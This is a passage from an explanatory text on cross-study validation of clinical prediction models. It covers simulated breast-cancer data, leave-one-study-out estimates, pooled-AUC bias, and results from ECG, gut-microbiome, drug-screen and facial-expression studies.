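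Without CAL and MSK, the ranks are as follows.

| Algorithm | Within-study: mean | Median | Upper quartile | Cross-study: mean | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plusminus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SuperPC | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Unicox | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| CoxBoost | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lasso | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

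Cross-study validation ranks CoxBoost fifth and the lasso last under every summary, while within-study validation ranks the lasso fifth, fourth or first, depending on the summary. The lasso's within-study rank probably varies more partly because each within-study summary is based on six scores, compared with 30 for each cross-study summary. So the real data provide only mixed evidence that the two methods rank algorithms differently. They also can't show which ranking is right, since nobody knows how the six algorithms would do on average over all possible breast-cancer studies.

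### How the simulation worked

The simulation was meant to provide that missing answer. It created 1,000 collections of eight studies in this way:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    draw 8 studies from the 8 real ones, with replacement
    for each drawn study i:
        draw 150 patients from study i, with replacement,
            and keep their real gene activity
        simulate a survival time for each patient
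            from the model for study i
    run within-study and cross-study validation
        for all six algorithms
```

The model for study i is a Cox model,

λ_i(t | x) = λ_i0(t) × exp(x · β_i),

where x is the patient's gene activity, β_i holds the weights of the genes, and λ_i0(t) is the hazard at time t for a patient whose risk score is zero. The researchers got β_i by running CoxBoost on the real study i, and they matched the survival times and the length of follow-up to the real data. Each study therefore has its own true weights, so the relation between genes and survival differs from study to study.

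The simulated data resembled the real data. For ridge regression, the correlation between the real and simulated cross-study scores was about 0.9, and CAL and MSK were outliers again. Bernau also tested the true weights for ST1, which a perfect algorithm would learn. They had a median C-index of about 0.68 on simulated patients from ST1, so no algorithm could be expected to do much better there. On several of the other simulated studies, they did no better than 0.5. Much of the cross-study loss in this simulation therefore comes from differences between the studies' true weights, and would remain even if an algorithm learned one study's weights perfectly.

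The simulation can't explain why CAL and MSK are outliers. CoxBoost had thousands of genes but only 75 and 57 patients in those studies, so many of the weights it found were probably noise. The simulation uses these weights as the true ones for CAL and MSK, so the two studies would look different from the others even if the disease were the same.

Because studies are drawn with replacement, on average only about five of the eight real studies appear in a collection, and one in eight of the "cross-study" pairs consists of two samples from the same real study. If those pairs score about as well as within-study validation does, they raise the average cross-study score by about 0.01. The mix of studies also varies between collections, and Bernau found that the average scores of almost all algorithms rose together in collections with few copies of the outlier studies.

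### What the simulation found

In the simulation, within-study scores averaged around 0.65 and cross-study scores around 0.55. This gap of 0.10 is larger than the 0.06 in the real data partly because the simulated collections include the outliers. When Bernau removed CAL and MSK from the simulation, cross-study scores rose clearly, within-study scores barely changed, and a smaller gap remained.

The researchers defined the correct ranking as the order of the algorithms' expected cross-study scores over all possible draws of studies and patients, and estimated it from the simulated collections. The C-index values in the table come from an early draft of the paper that Parmigiani showed in his 2018 talk, and the ranks come from the later version. Both use the mean to summarise a matrix. The estimated ranks are medians over the 1,000 collections, so algorithms can tie.

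| Algorithm | Expected cross-study C-index | True rank | Rank by cross-study validation | Rank by within-study validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.564 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plusminus | 0.562 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SuperPC | 0.556 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Unicox | 0.554 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| CoxBoost | 0.550 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lasso | 0.546 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The early draft had the same average cross-study score as the later version, 0.55, but its within-study scores averaged about 0.8, compared with 0.65 in the later version. The slides do not explain the change. The size of the simulated gap therefore depended heavily on details of the procedure that the researchers later revised.

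Cross-study validation recovered the true ranking better than within-study validation did. After the removal of CAL and MSK, its median Kendall correlation with the true ranking was 0.8, compared with 0.6 for within-study validation. A correlation of 0.6 means that three of the 15 pairs of algorithms are in the wrong order, and 0.8 lies between one and two wrong pairs. The improvement is small in practice, because the best and worst algorithms differ by less than 0.02 in expected C-index.

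The comparison also favours cross-study validation by design, since the true ranking is based on expected cross-study score. This is the right target for a model that other hospitals will use. For a model that stays in one hospital, the researchers used a second test, measuring how closely an algorithm's risk scores matched the true ones within each collection. The median correlation was 0.6 when the algorithm had trained on the same study and 0.2 when it had trained on another. They then ranked the algorithms separately by each of these two measures.

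Within-study validation was slightly better at recovering the same-study ranking when the collections included the outliers, CAL and MSK. Without them, cross-study validation was better even at this. Bernau had not expected that result, and points out that cross-validation tests models trained on three quarters of the data instead of the model that the researcher will use. Another likely reason is that a matrix for eight studies has 56 cross-study scores and only eight within-study scores, so the cross-study average is less noisy. If so, a hospital with access to several similar studies might do well to compare algorithms across all of them, even if it plans to use the model only on its own patients.

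### Is CoxBoost a specialist?

In the simulation, within-study validation ranked CoxBoost third, but its true rank was fifth. CoxBoost was also one or two places higher in the same-study ranking than in the ranking for other studies. Bernau and colleagues conclude that CoxBoost and ridge regression tend most strongly to specialise in the study they train on, but say that six algorithms and one collection of data sets are too few to be conclusive.

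The evidence on CoxBoost is weaker than it looks, because CoxBoost produced the true weights in the simulation. Within each simulated study, survival times follow the kind of model that CoxBoost tends to find, which probably gives it an advantage there. In the real data, it ranks between fourth and sixth in within-study validation and fifth in cross-study validation, so it shows no sign of being a specialist. The researchers note that they could have used another algorithm to produce the weights. Unicox would have been a poor choice, since its risk scores were as high as 20, which caused numerical problems when simulating survival times. Ridge regression spreads the weight over all genes, so a second version of the simulation using it would have been useful.

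### A check on new data from the same study

The gap between 0.65 and 0.55 could have two causes. Cross-validation might overstate accuracy even for new patients from the same study, or only for patients from other studies. Bernau tested this by simulating two separate data sets from one study, training on the first and testing on the second. The cross-validation scores were slightly lower than the scores on the second data set, as expected, because cross-validation trains its models on fewer patients. Cross-validation therefore slightly understated accuracy on new data from the same study and overstated it only for other studies.

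This check is less clean than one with entirely new patients, because both data sets draw their gene activity from the same real people and only the survival times are new. When 150 patients are drawn with replacement from CAL's 75, any given patient in the second data set has an 87% chance of also being in the first. For ST1, with 507 patients, the chance is 26%. Copies of a patient can also fall into both the training part and the test part of the cross-validation. Both scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be for new patients, and the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

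### How far the results apply

The experiment covers one disease, one type of tumour and one family of microarrays. Studies that used different instruments would probably have differed more. The researchers also chose data sets that recorded a particular outcome, so these may be better documented than most. The gap of 0.06 is therefore specific to these studies, and later sections cover other kinds of data, where the gap is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. The simulation also can't separate the causes of the gap, because the patients, the gene activity and the true weights all change together from study to study. Later simulations by some of the same researchers changed them one at a time.

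The ranking of the six algorithms is the least secure result, because the differences between them are so small that even the choice of software could matter. *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) compares R and Python programs that are supposed to calculate the same C-index and finds that they can give different values on public breast-cancer data. The programs differ in how they handle ties and patients who leave a study early. A single experiment can avoid part of this problem by using one program for every algorithm. If the C-indexes of two algorithms come from different papers, they could easily differ by 0.02 for reasons that have nothing to do with the algorithms.

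## Training on all studies but one

Each of the breast-cancer models was trained on a single study. A developer who plans to pool several studies can use the leave-one-study-out design instead.

```
for each study v:
    pool all the studies except v into one training set
    choose the algorithm's settings, using only that training set
    train a model on the whole training set with those settings
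    W(v) = score of the model on study v
report every W(v) and their average
train the final model on all S studies
```

Some studies can stay in the training set throughout. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether treatment before surgery will clear a breast tumour. Its developers had five groups of patients, kept two in every training set, and held out the other three one at a time. This gave three scores, none of which measures performance on patients like those in the two permanent training groups. The developers also used these scores to choose settings, so the scores are not an independent test of the resulting model.

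### What the scores estimate

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, treat each study as a random draw from a population of possible studies. They show that the leave-one-study-out average is then an unbiased estimate of the error of a model trained on S − 1 studies and tested on a newly drawn one. Random cross-validation on the pooled data puts patients from every study into every fold, so it estimates the error for new patients from the same S studies.

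A simple example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose an algorithm predicts a blood measurement for every new patient by taking the average of its training patients. Within a study, patients vary with variance 1. The studies' true averages vary around an overall mean with variance 0.5, and each study has 100 patients. A model trained on K studies then has an expected squared error in a new study of

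1 + 0.5 + (0.5 + 0.01) / K.

The 1 comes from differences between patients, and the 0.5 comes from the new study's distance from the overall mean. The last term is the error in the training average, which shrinks as K grows. K is S for the final model, S − 1 for the leave-one-study-out models, and 1 for the leave-one-in models. In random five-fold cross-validation, the test patients' own study contributes to the training average. If each fold takes 20 patients from every study, the expected error is 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1/S) + 1/(80S).

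| Studies | Final model in a new study | Leave-one-study-out | Random five-fold | Leave-one-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.48 | 2.01 |

The leave-one-study-out estimate is slightly pessimistic because the final model trains on one more study than the tested models do. It is too pessimistic by 0.085 with three studies and by 0.006 with ten, while random cross-validation is too optimistic by 0.33 with three and by 0.10 with ten. The leave-one-study-out estimate is pessimistic only when an extra study improves the model, so it could be optimistic if the collection contains an outlier study that makes the pooled model worse.

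Geras and Sutton found the same pattern in real data. They used Amazon product reviews from ten categories, such as books or kitchen equipment, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in each, and treated each category as a study. They trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They drew some categories at random, set one aside as the new study, ran both kinds of cross-validation on the rest, and compared the estimates with the error in the category set aside. Random cross-validation underestimated the error, even though each of its models trained on fewer reviews than the final one, and leave-one-study-out overestimated it. As they added categories or reviews, the leave-one-study-out estimate approached the true error, while the random estimate approached a different value.

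### Comparison with the leave-one-in design

Both designs train S final models for each algorithm, but the leave-one-study-out models train on much more data. In the ECG experiment described below, the five sources have 103,438 recordings. A leave-one-in model trains on about 20,700 of them on average, and a leave-one-study-out model trains on about 82,800. Training all five leave-one-study-out models therefore involves processing four times as much data, and it takes more than four times as long for algorithms whose training time rises more than proportionally with the number of patients.

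Leave-one-study-out training sets are closer in size and variety to the released model's training set than single studies are, but the results give less information about individual studies. Suppose that D is an outlier among the four invented hospitals A to D. When D is the test study, a low score would show that models trained on the other three do not work there, but not that D is a poor training set. When A is the test study, D is one of three training studies, and A's score may fall a little without any sign of the cause. To see D's effect, the researcher has to repeat the exercise without D and check whether the scores for A, B and C improve. The leave-one-in matrix shows D's weakness as a training set directly, as a row of low scores.

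Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, argue against pooling the training studies. In their example, three studies of ten observations each have true averages −μ, 0 and μ. Observations vary around their study's average with variance 1, and the prediction is again the average of the training data. If the middle study is held out, the true averages of the other two cancel, and the expected error is 1.05 however large μ is. Afendras and Markatou call this a pathology because the error does not reflect how different the studies may be. They would train on one study at a time, which gives an average error of 1.1 + 2μ², compared with 1.05 + 1.5μ² for leave-one-study-out.

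With μ = 1, the three leave-one-study-out errors are 3.30, 1.05 and 3.30. The low value for the middle study is correct, because a model trained on both outer studies predicts it well. If the developer intends to pool the studies, the estimate should include this advantage. The example is a better argument for reporting every score, since the average of 2.55 matches none of the three and doesn't show whether the next study will resemble the middle one or the outer ones. If each laboratory will train on its own data, the leave-one-in average of 3.1 is the relevant figure.

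### How precise the average is

The leave-one-study-out average is the mean of only S scores. If the true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.06, an average over five hospitals has a standard error of at least 0.06 / √5 = 0.027, however many patients each hospital has. The scores also depend on each other. With five studies, any two training sets share three of their four studies, and each test study is also used to train the models tested on the others.

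This dependence makes the variance hard to estimate, and Geras and Sutton proved that no unbiased estimator of it exists. The variance includes the covariance between the errors in different studies. The expected product of the errors in studies A and B is their covariance plus the product of the two studies' average errors, and a researcher with only one collection of studies cannot separate these two parts.

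They therefore looked for estimators with a small bias. A simple estimator adds up the squared standard errors of the S study scores and divides by S². Its estimates were always too small in their experiment, because it leaves out the dependence. Doubling it made the bias negligible when each category had many reviews. Both formulas measure how much the average would change with new reviews from the same ten categories. They don't include the variation from using different categories, so an interval built on them would be too narrow for forecasting performance in an eleventh category.

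### What happens as studies accumulate

In the blood-measurement example, the random estimate rises as studies are added, the leave-one-study-out estimate falls, and both approach 1.5. Chang and Geman (2015), in *Tracking Cross-Validated Estimates of Prediction Error as Studies Accumulate*, derived a similar pattern for classification into two groups. They assumed unlimited data in each study and the best possible classifier for the studies in the training set. Then the leave-one-study-out error is higher than the random error for any number of studies, the random error rises on average as studies are added, and both approach the lowest error that a single rule can reach in the whole population.

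The gap can therefore close partly because the random estimate gets worse. A closed gap also doesn't mean the hospitals are alike. In the example, the 0.5 from differences between studies remains in both estimates however many studies the developer adds, and only data from the new hospital could reduce it.

In *Measuring the Effect of Inter-Study Variability on Estimating Prediction Error*, Ma, Sung and colleagues (2014) measured the gap in real data. They collected 1,470 microarray samples of lung tissue from 26 studies and trained classifiers to recognise healthy tissue and five diseases. They used a support vector machine, which separates classes by the boundary with the widest margin, and ISSAC, which compares the activity of pairs of genes. For each type of tissue, they measured sensitivity by ten-fold random cross-validation and by holding out whole studies. The gap in the table is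 the first sensitivity minus the second.

| Tissue | Studies | Samples | Gap, support vector machine | Gap, ISSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 17 | 469 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Adenocarcinoma | 14 | 580 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 7 | 239 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Large cell carcinoma | 4 | 49 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4 | 63 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Asthma | 3 | 70 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

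The gap is larger for tissues with fewer studies, but the number of studies may not be the only reason. All the cancer samples came from surgery, while the asthma samples came from brushing the airways or washing cells out of the lungs. Holding out one of the three asthma studies can therefore mean testing on a different type of sample, as well as on data from a different laboratory.

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of studies for the same tissue, which removes this problem. For the three tissues with the most data, they randomly drew between two and all of the available studies, repeated each draw five times, and ran both kinds of validation. With two studies, study-wise sensitivity was far below random sensitivity. It rose towards the random value as they added studies, by less each time. Adding studies usually adds patients too, so some of the improvement may come from the larger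 training set.

They propose using these curves to decide what to do next. If the gap is still large, data from more laboratories should help. If it has closed and the sensitivity is still too low, more data of the same kind probably won't help much, and the developer needs other measurements or a different definition of the disease.

Sensitivity for a single class can be misleading, as their results from RNA sequencing, a newer way to measure gene activity, suggest. They used four studies of adenocarcinoma and healthy tissue. Models trained on a single study still found 94% of the cancers in the other studies, so the researchers concluded that differences between studies hardly affect this diagnosis. But these models recognised only 56% of healthy samples, and models trained on two studies that included healthy tissue recognised 68%, compared with 98% in random cross-validation. A model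 that calls nearly everything cancer would also have high sensitivity for cancer. One of the four studies contributed only cancers and another only healthy tissue, so a model trained on both could separate the classes using differences between the laboratories. An AUC for each held-out study with both classes would have been easier to interpret.

### The electrocardiogram experiment

Leinonen and colleagues tested how close both kinds of estimate come to an algorithm's performance in a new hospital. They used the five ECG sources, prepared as described earlier, and four algorithms that predict 16 diagnoses and normal heart rhythm. Two neural networks, a residual network and a transformer, take the ECG signal itself as input. Logistic regression and XGBoost use 22 numbers for each recording, including the patient's age and sex and measures of heart-rate variability. The main score is the macro-AUC,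 the average of the AUCs for the separate diagnoses.

In the single-source part, the researchers trained on one source and tested on each of the other four. They also ran five-fold cross-validation on the training source and defined the error as the cross-validation score minus the test score, so a positive error means that cross-validation was too optimistic. Averaged over the four test sources, the error in macro-AUC was positive for 19 of the 20 combinations of algorithm and training source, with a mean of about 0.055. The largest error was 0.134, for the transformer trained on data from the hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo. The only negative error was −0.008, for logistic regression trained on the American source.

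Large sources could still have large errors. Shaoxing and Ningbo, which supplied 43,814 recordings, had the largest, averaging 0.086 over the four algorithms. The American source, which supplied 8,892, had the smallest, averaging 0.011.

The errors were about twice as large, 0.124 on average, for the micro-AUC, which pools all pairs of recording and diagnosis before ranking them. A model raises its micro-AUC by giving high scores to diagnoses that are common in its training data, and this gain doesn't transfer to other sources. For example, 38% of the recordings from Shaoxing and Ningbo show a slow heartbeat, compared with 3% of those from the German source.

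In the multi-source part, the researchers held out one source as the new hospital and used the other four for training. They estimated performance from the four training sources in two ways, by random four-fold cross-validation and by holding out each of the four in turn. Then they trained one final model on all four and tested it on the held-out source. They repeated this with each of the five sources as the new hospital. Both estimates are for the same final model, so any difference in their errors comes from the estimation method. The table shows the errors in macro-AUC. The spread is the standard deviation of the five errors, and the typical error is √(mean² + spread²).

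| Algorithm | Random: mean | Random: spread | Random: typical | Source held out: mean | Source held out: spread | Source held out: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

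Random cross-validation was too optimistic for every algorithm. Holding out sources gave mean errors close to zero, except for the transformer, where the estimate was pessimistic. The spread was larger with held-out sources for three of the four algorithms here, and for all four in micro-AUC. The typical error was smaller with held-out sources in all eight comparisons. It fell by 65% for XGBoost but by only 6% for the transformer, because holding out sources replaced an optimistic error of 0.040 with a pessimistic one of 0.030. Leinonen and colleagues argue that pessimistic estimates are better than optimistic ones for clinical models.

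Individual estimates can be inaccurate even when their mean error is near zero. The residual network's mean of −0.006 and spread of 0.137 could come, for example, from errors of −0.21, −0.05, 0.00, 0.08 and 0.15. These nearly cancel, but a developer interested in one new hospital will get only one of them. With an error of −0.21, the model would do 0.21 better than the estimate, and with an error of 0.15 it would do 0.15 worse. An estimate from four sources is an average over them, so it will be wrong whenever the fifth is much easier or harder to predict.

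Five experiments also can't establish that the bias is zero. If the five errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the residual network's mean error would run from about −0.18 to 0.16. They are not quite independent, since any two final models share three training sources. Three of the five sources are Chinese and supply over 70% of the recordings, which limits what the experiment can show about hospitals elsewhere. The sources do differ detectably, since a network could identify a recording's source from the signal and the patient's age and sex in 97% of cases.

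The random four-fold scores hardly changed from one new hospital to the next and varied little between folds, which can make them look reliable. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that a stable validation score can still measure the wrong thing. In its scenario on medical centres, accuracy was 93.0% when the random split mixed centres and 76.7% when centres were left out. Repeating the random split a hundred times would only make the 93.0% more precise. The results in seven of the guide's eight scenarios are constructed, probably including this one, so the 16.3-point difference illustrates the mistake without measuring how large it usually is. The guide also cautions that leaving out one centre at a time gives very uncertain estimates when there are few centres.

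### Training on the same study, the others, or all of them

Like a weak column in the performance matrix, a low leave-one-study-out score may mean that the study differs from the others or that its patients are hard to predict. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *SOAK*, add the comparisons needed to tell these apart. The name stands for "Same/Other/All K-fold cross-validation". The researcher divides every study into K folds and does the following for each study v and each fold:

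```
test set  = patients of study v in this fold
Same      = patients of study v in the other folds
Other     = patients of the other studies, outside this fold
All       = Same and Other together
train one model on each of Same, Other and All
score all three models on the test set
```

With four studies and ten folds, this takes 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 models, plus those trained to choose settings. The difference between Other and Same shows whether models from elsewhere can match a local one. The difference between All and Same shows whether a hospital gains by adding other hospitals' records to its own. The Dutch intensive-care study compared Other with Same for its university hospital, whose own model did better than one trained on the other two hospitals. A model trained on all three would have shown whether the university hospital should combine its records with the others' or use only its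 own.

Hocking and colleagues first checked that the method gives sensible results. They trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits and tested it on other image collections. Training on the other collection raised the error rate by 78 to 85 percentage points when the two collections were digits and clothing, and by 73 to 75 points when both were digits but one was rotated by 90 degrees. With both sets of digits upright, the increase was still 37 to 39 points, probably because the images were scaled differently in the two collections.

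They then divided five sets of environmental data by place, such as by river or by forest fire. Adding data from other places generally did not help. In an American survey of children's health, combining the 2019 and 2020 answers slightly improved the prediction of autism. They also applied the method to 11 benchmark data sets with fixed training and test parts. In nine, the two parts were similar, as expected from a random division. In the remaining two, the error was 5 to 25 points higher when training on one part and testing on the other than when training and testing on the same part. One of these two contains recordings of spoken vowels, and its parts come from different speakers, so each part is much like a separate study.

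The three training sets differ in size, which complicates the comparison. If one hospital has 100 patients and the others have 1,000 in total, the Other model can predict better even if the hospitals differ, because it has ten times as much training data. A tie between Other and Same can also hide a difference between hospitals that the extra data has offset. Using the same number of patients in each training set would separate the effect of sample size from that of differences between hospitals. Hocking and colleagues test the differences between models with a paired t-test on the K fold scores, which finds too many significant results because the folds are not independent. The test also concerns only the studies in the collection, so a significant benefit from pooling these four hospitals is only weak evidence that a fifth would gain from joining them.

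### Scoring each held-out study separately

After a leave-one-study-out run, every patient has one prediction from a model that did not train on that patient's study. Pooling these predictions to calculate a single AUC can give a badly wrong answer, because the predictions come from different models.

The problem is easiest to see when the researcher leaves out one patient at a time. Suppose five of ten patients are ill. Of the nine training patients, four (44%) are ill if the held-out patient is ill, and five (56%) are ill if the held-out patient is healthy. A model that always predicts the average of its training data therefore predicts 44% for every ill patient and 56% for every healthy one. Its pooled AUC is 0, the worst possible value, although the model is only guessing.

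Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this effect distributional bias. In leave-one-out testing, a rule that predicts the negative of the training average gets a perfect AUC of 1 on any data set. Ordinary algorithms tend to predict values near the training average when they are unsure, so their AUC comes out too low. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which stay less close to the average, scored 0.48. The effect also appeared in 49 public data sets, each cut down to 50 cases. The median AUC of logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out testing and 0.81 after a correction. The effect is strongest for models that shrink their coefficients heavily, so it can also lead researchers to choose settings that shrink them too little.

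Leaving out a whole study can change the share of ill people in the training data much more than leaving out one patient, so the same effect can be large. Suppose studies A, B and C have 100 patients each, of whom 20, 50 and 80 are ill. The model has again learned nothing and predicts the share of ill people in its training data.

| Held-out study | Ill | Healthy | Prediction for everyone | AUC within the study |
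|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 65% | 0.50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 35% | 0.50 |

All patients within a study tie, so each study's AUC is 0.50, which is correct. The pooled data have 150 ill and 150 healthy patients, which gives 22,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient ranks higher in 20 × 70 pairs where the ill patient is from A and 50 × 20 where the ill patient is from B, 2,400 in total. Another 5,700 pairs tie and count half. The pooled AUC is (2,400 + 2,850) / 22,500 = 0.23.

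Pooling can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose one predictor is the type of clinic, which tracks the share of ill people, so that the models predict 20% in A, 50% in B and 80% in C. The pooled AUC is then 0.77, although the models give all patients in the same hospital the same risk and so don't help a doctor rank them.

Calculating the AUC separately in each held-out study avoids both errors, because it compares only patients who received predictions from the same model. The researcher can then average the S values. An unweighted average describes a typical hospital, and an average weighted by the number of patients describes a typical patient in the collection. A study with no ill patients or no healthy patients has no AUC, and the researcher should report that the value is missing instead of adding the study's patients to another study.

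Austin and colleagues correct leave-one-out testing by removing one randomly chosen training patient of the opposite class each time, which keeps the share of ill people the same in every training set. In the ten-patient example, every model would then train on four ill and four healthy people. When whole studies are held out, this correction would discard many patients. To give all three training sets above the same share of ill people, the researcher would have to remove 60 of the 130 ill patients when A is held out and 60 of the 130 healthy people when C is held out. The correction also wouldn't remove the false gain from the type of clinic.

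Researchers still need to check calibration in each held-out study, since the models in the example predict an average risk of 65% in a hospital where 20% of patients are ill.

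## Results from microbiome, drug-response, image and text data

The cross-study gap was about 0.06 in the breast-cancer data (C-index) and averaged about 0.055 in the single-source part of the electrocardiogram experiment (macro-AUC). In similar experiments on gut bacteria, drug screens, images of faces and written text, some researchers found much larger gaps and others found almost none.

### Predicting disease from gut bacteria

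Many research groups have studied gut bacteria in the same diseases and published their data, so the field is well suited to cross-study validation. Each group collects stool from patients and healthy people, sequences the DNA in it, and calculates the share of each kind of bacterium. Cheaper studies sequence one marker gene, 16S, which often identifies only the genus, a group of related species. Shotgun sequencing reads all the DNA and can identify species.

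Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Gut Microbiome as an Independent Diagnostic Tool for 20 Diseases*, applied the leave-one-in design to 83 cohorts with 9,708 samples. The average AUC was 0.77 within cohorts and 0.64 between them. For intestinal diseases it fell from 0.81 to 0.73, but for the other diseases the cross-cohort average was 0.54, little better than guessing. The within-cohort scores did not predict this gap, because they did not differ significantly between the categories of disease.

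The researchers suggest that a disease of the intestine changes the bacteria directly, and that this effect is strong enough to outweigh differences in diet, medication and laboratory methods. If so, classifiers should transfer badly for intestinal conditions that change the gut only slightly, and they do. The average cross-cohort AUC was 0.79 for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and 0.74 for colorectal cancer, but only 0.55 for irritable bowel syndrome. It was 0.59 for adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer, but the published studies in the review *Gut microbiome biomarkers for colorectal cancer detection* report an average of 0.79 for adenoma. Li and colleagues adjusted all the cohorts together for batch effects before testing, so their test cohorts were not completely independent of the training data.

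### Colorectal cancer and Parkinson's disease

*Pooled analysis of 3,741 stool metagenomes from 18 cohorts* (Piccinno, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 public data sets on colorectal cancer with six new ones, though two of the 18 had no healthy controls. Models that distinguished cancer patients from healthy people had an average AUC of 0.87 within a cohort, about 0.72 when trained on one cohort and tested on another, and 0.85 in the leave-one-study-out design. Scores on the held-out cohorts ranged from 0.71 to 0.97. An earlier analysis with fewer cohorts had averaged 0.81.

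The researchers also tested whether the models respond to the tumour itself. One cohort included 95 patients with advanced cancer who still had their original tumour and 68 who had had it surgically removed. A classifier trained on the other studies to separate patients from healthy people also separated these two groups, with an AUC of 0.78. This would be hard to explain if the classifier had learned only the effects of particular laboratories' procedures.

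A single cohort can still be a poor training set, even for colorectal cancer. *Gut microbiome differences and disease risk in colorectal cancer relatives* describes models that were each trained on one of nine cohorts from around the world and tested on the same cohort from Zhengzhou, China. Their AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 and averaged 0.64.

*Machine learning-based meta-analysis reveals gut microbiome alterations associated with Parkinson's disease* (Romano, Wirbel and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to 4,489 samples from 22 studies. The average AUC was 0.72 when models were trained and tested within the same study, 0.61 when they were trained on one study and tested on another, and 0.68 when they were trained on all the studies but one and tested on that one. In the 16S data, the study a sample came from explained 19.9% of the variation in bacteria, while having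 Parkinson's explained at most 1%.

The best within-study scores were again a poor guide to which studies to train on. A model trained on a German study of 59 people had an AUC of 0.85 within that study but averaged 0.57 on the others. In the 16S data, two studies with very high within-study scores were also easier for outside models to predict, but their own models did badly on other studies. The chest X-ray collections described earlier had the same pattern.

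When tested on a different study, colorectal cancer models score 0.22 above guessing, compared with 0.11 for Parkinson's models. The colorectal models lose more between studies (0.15 compared with 0.11), but they start from a higher score.

More data seems to help Parkinson's models, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained on growing numbers of samples, fitted a straight line to the results, and estimated that a 16S model would need about 2,400 training samples to reach a median AUC of 0.70 on a new cohort (95% interval 0.64 to 0.76). Romano and colleagues' 16S models provide a rough check. Each leave-one-study-out model trained on more than 2,600 samples, and the average AUC was 0.675. This is inside the interval but below the forecast, so the gains may be levelling off. With shotgun data, the average was 0.72 from fewer than half as many samples. For colorectal cancer, Li and colleagues reached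 0.73 with only about 40 samples drawn from several cohorts.

The Parkinson's signal in the shotgun data may also be fairly simple. When Romano and colleagues retrained the models on only the 20 bacterial features that differed most between patients and healthy people in each training set, the average held-out AUC stayed at 0.72.

Kumar, Lorusso and colleagues (2026) write in *A data-driven universal gut microbiome health assessment* that the field still lacks classifiers that reliably separate healthy from ill people across independent cohorts. This seems right for most diseases outside the gut, but too pessimistic for colorectal cancer.

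### Predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs

The benchmark by Partin and colleagues uses the five drug screens described earlier to compare five neural networks with LGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. For each of the six models, the researchers calculated a performance matrix of R² values, called G, and three summaries of it.

Suppose a model trained on one screen has an R² of 0.80 on held-out data from that screen and 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.20 on the other four.

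- G_a is the average of the four cross-study scores, here 0.20.
- G_n divides each score by the within-study score, which gives 0.75, 0.375, 0.125 and −0.25.
- G_na is the average of those four ratios, here 0.25. It always equals G_a divided by the within-study score.

G_a is the better measure of how useful a model will be on another screen, because a high G_na can come from a weak within-study score, as it did for tCNNS.

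Every algorithm did much worse on screens it wasn't trained on, and many cross-study R² values were negative. UNO, a neural network, had the highest average within-study score. Its R² was 0.84 within CTRPv2, the largest screen, and 0.63 when it was trained on CTRPv2 and tested on CCLE, which was one of the better cross-study results. Random variation between splits can't explain the drop of 0.21, since the standard deviation of UNO's score over the ten splits of CTRPv2 was only 0.006.

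A model with a high within-study score can still predict poorly on other data sets. HiDRA, another neural network, had an average within-study R² of 0.758, only 0.027 below UNO's. But when it was trained on the screen GDSCv1, its within-study R² was 0.722 and its G_na was 0.088, so its average R² on the other four screens was only about 0.06.

Partin and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best for every pair of screens. They tuned the algorithms only lightly and did not test whether the differences between them were significant, so the order of the top few is uncertain. For future work, they propose holding out whole drugs or whole cell lines instead of splitting the data at random.

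### Detecting facial muscle movements in images

Psychologists describe facial expressions with a standard list of numbered muscle movements, such as raising the corners of the lips or lowering the brows. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that detect 12 of these movements. Most papers in this field report F1 scores from cross-validation on one data set and claim progress based on gains of 0.01 or 0.02.

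The researchers first measured how much such scores depend on the way the data are split. They randomly divided the people in one data set, BP4D+, into three folds, so that no person was in both the training and the test part, and did this four times with the same type of network. For each movement, they multiplied the standard deviation of F1 across folds by 1.96 to get a 95% margin. The average margin over the 12 movements was ±0.065 for F1 and ±0.034 for AUC. Scores varied most for rare movements. For pressing the lips together, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 across folds.

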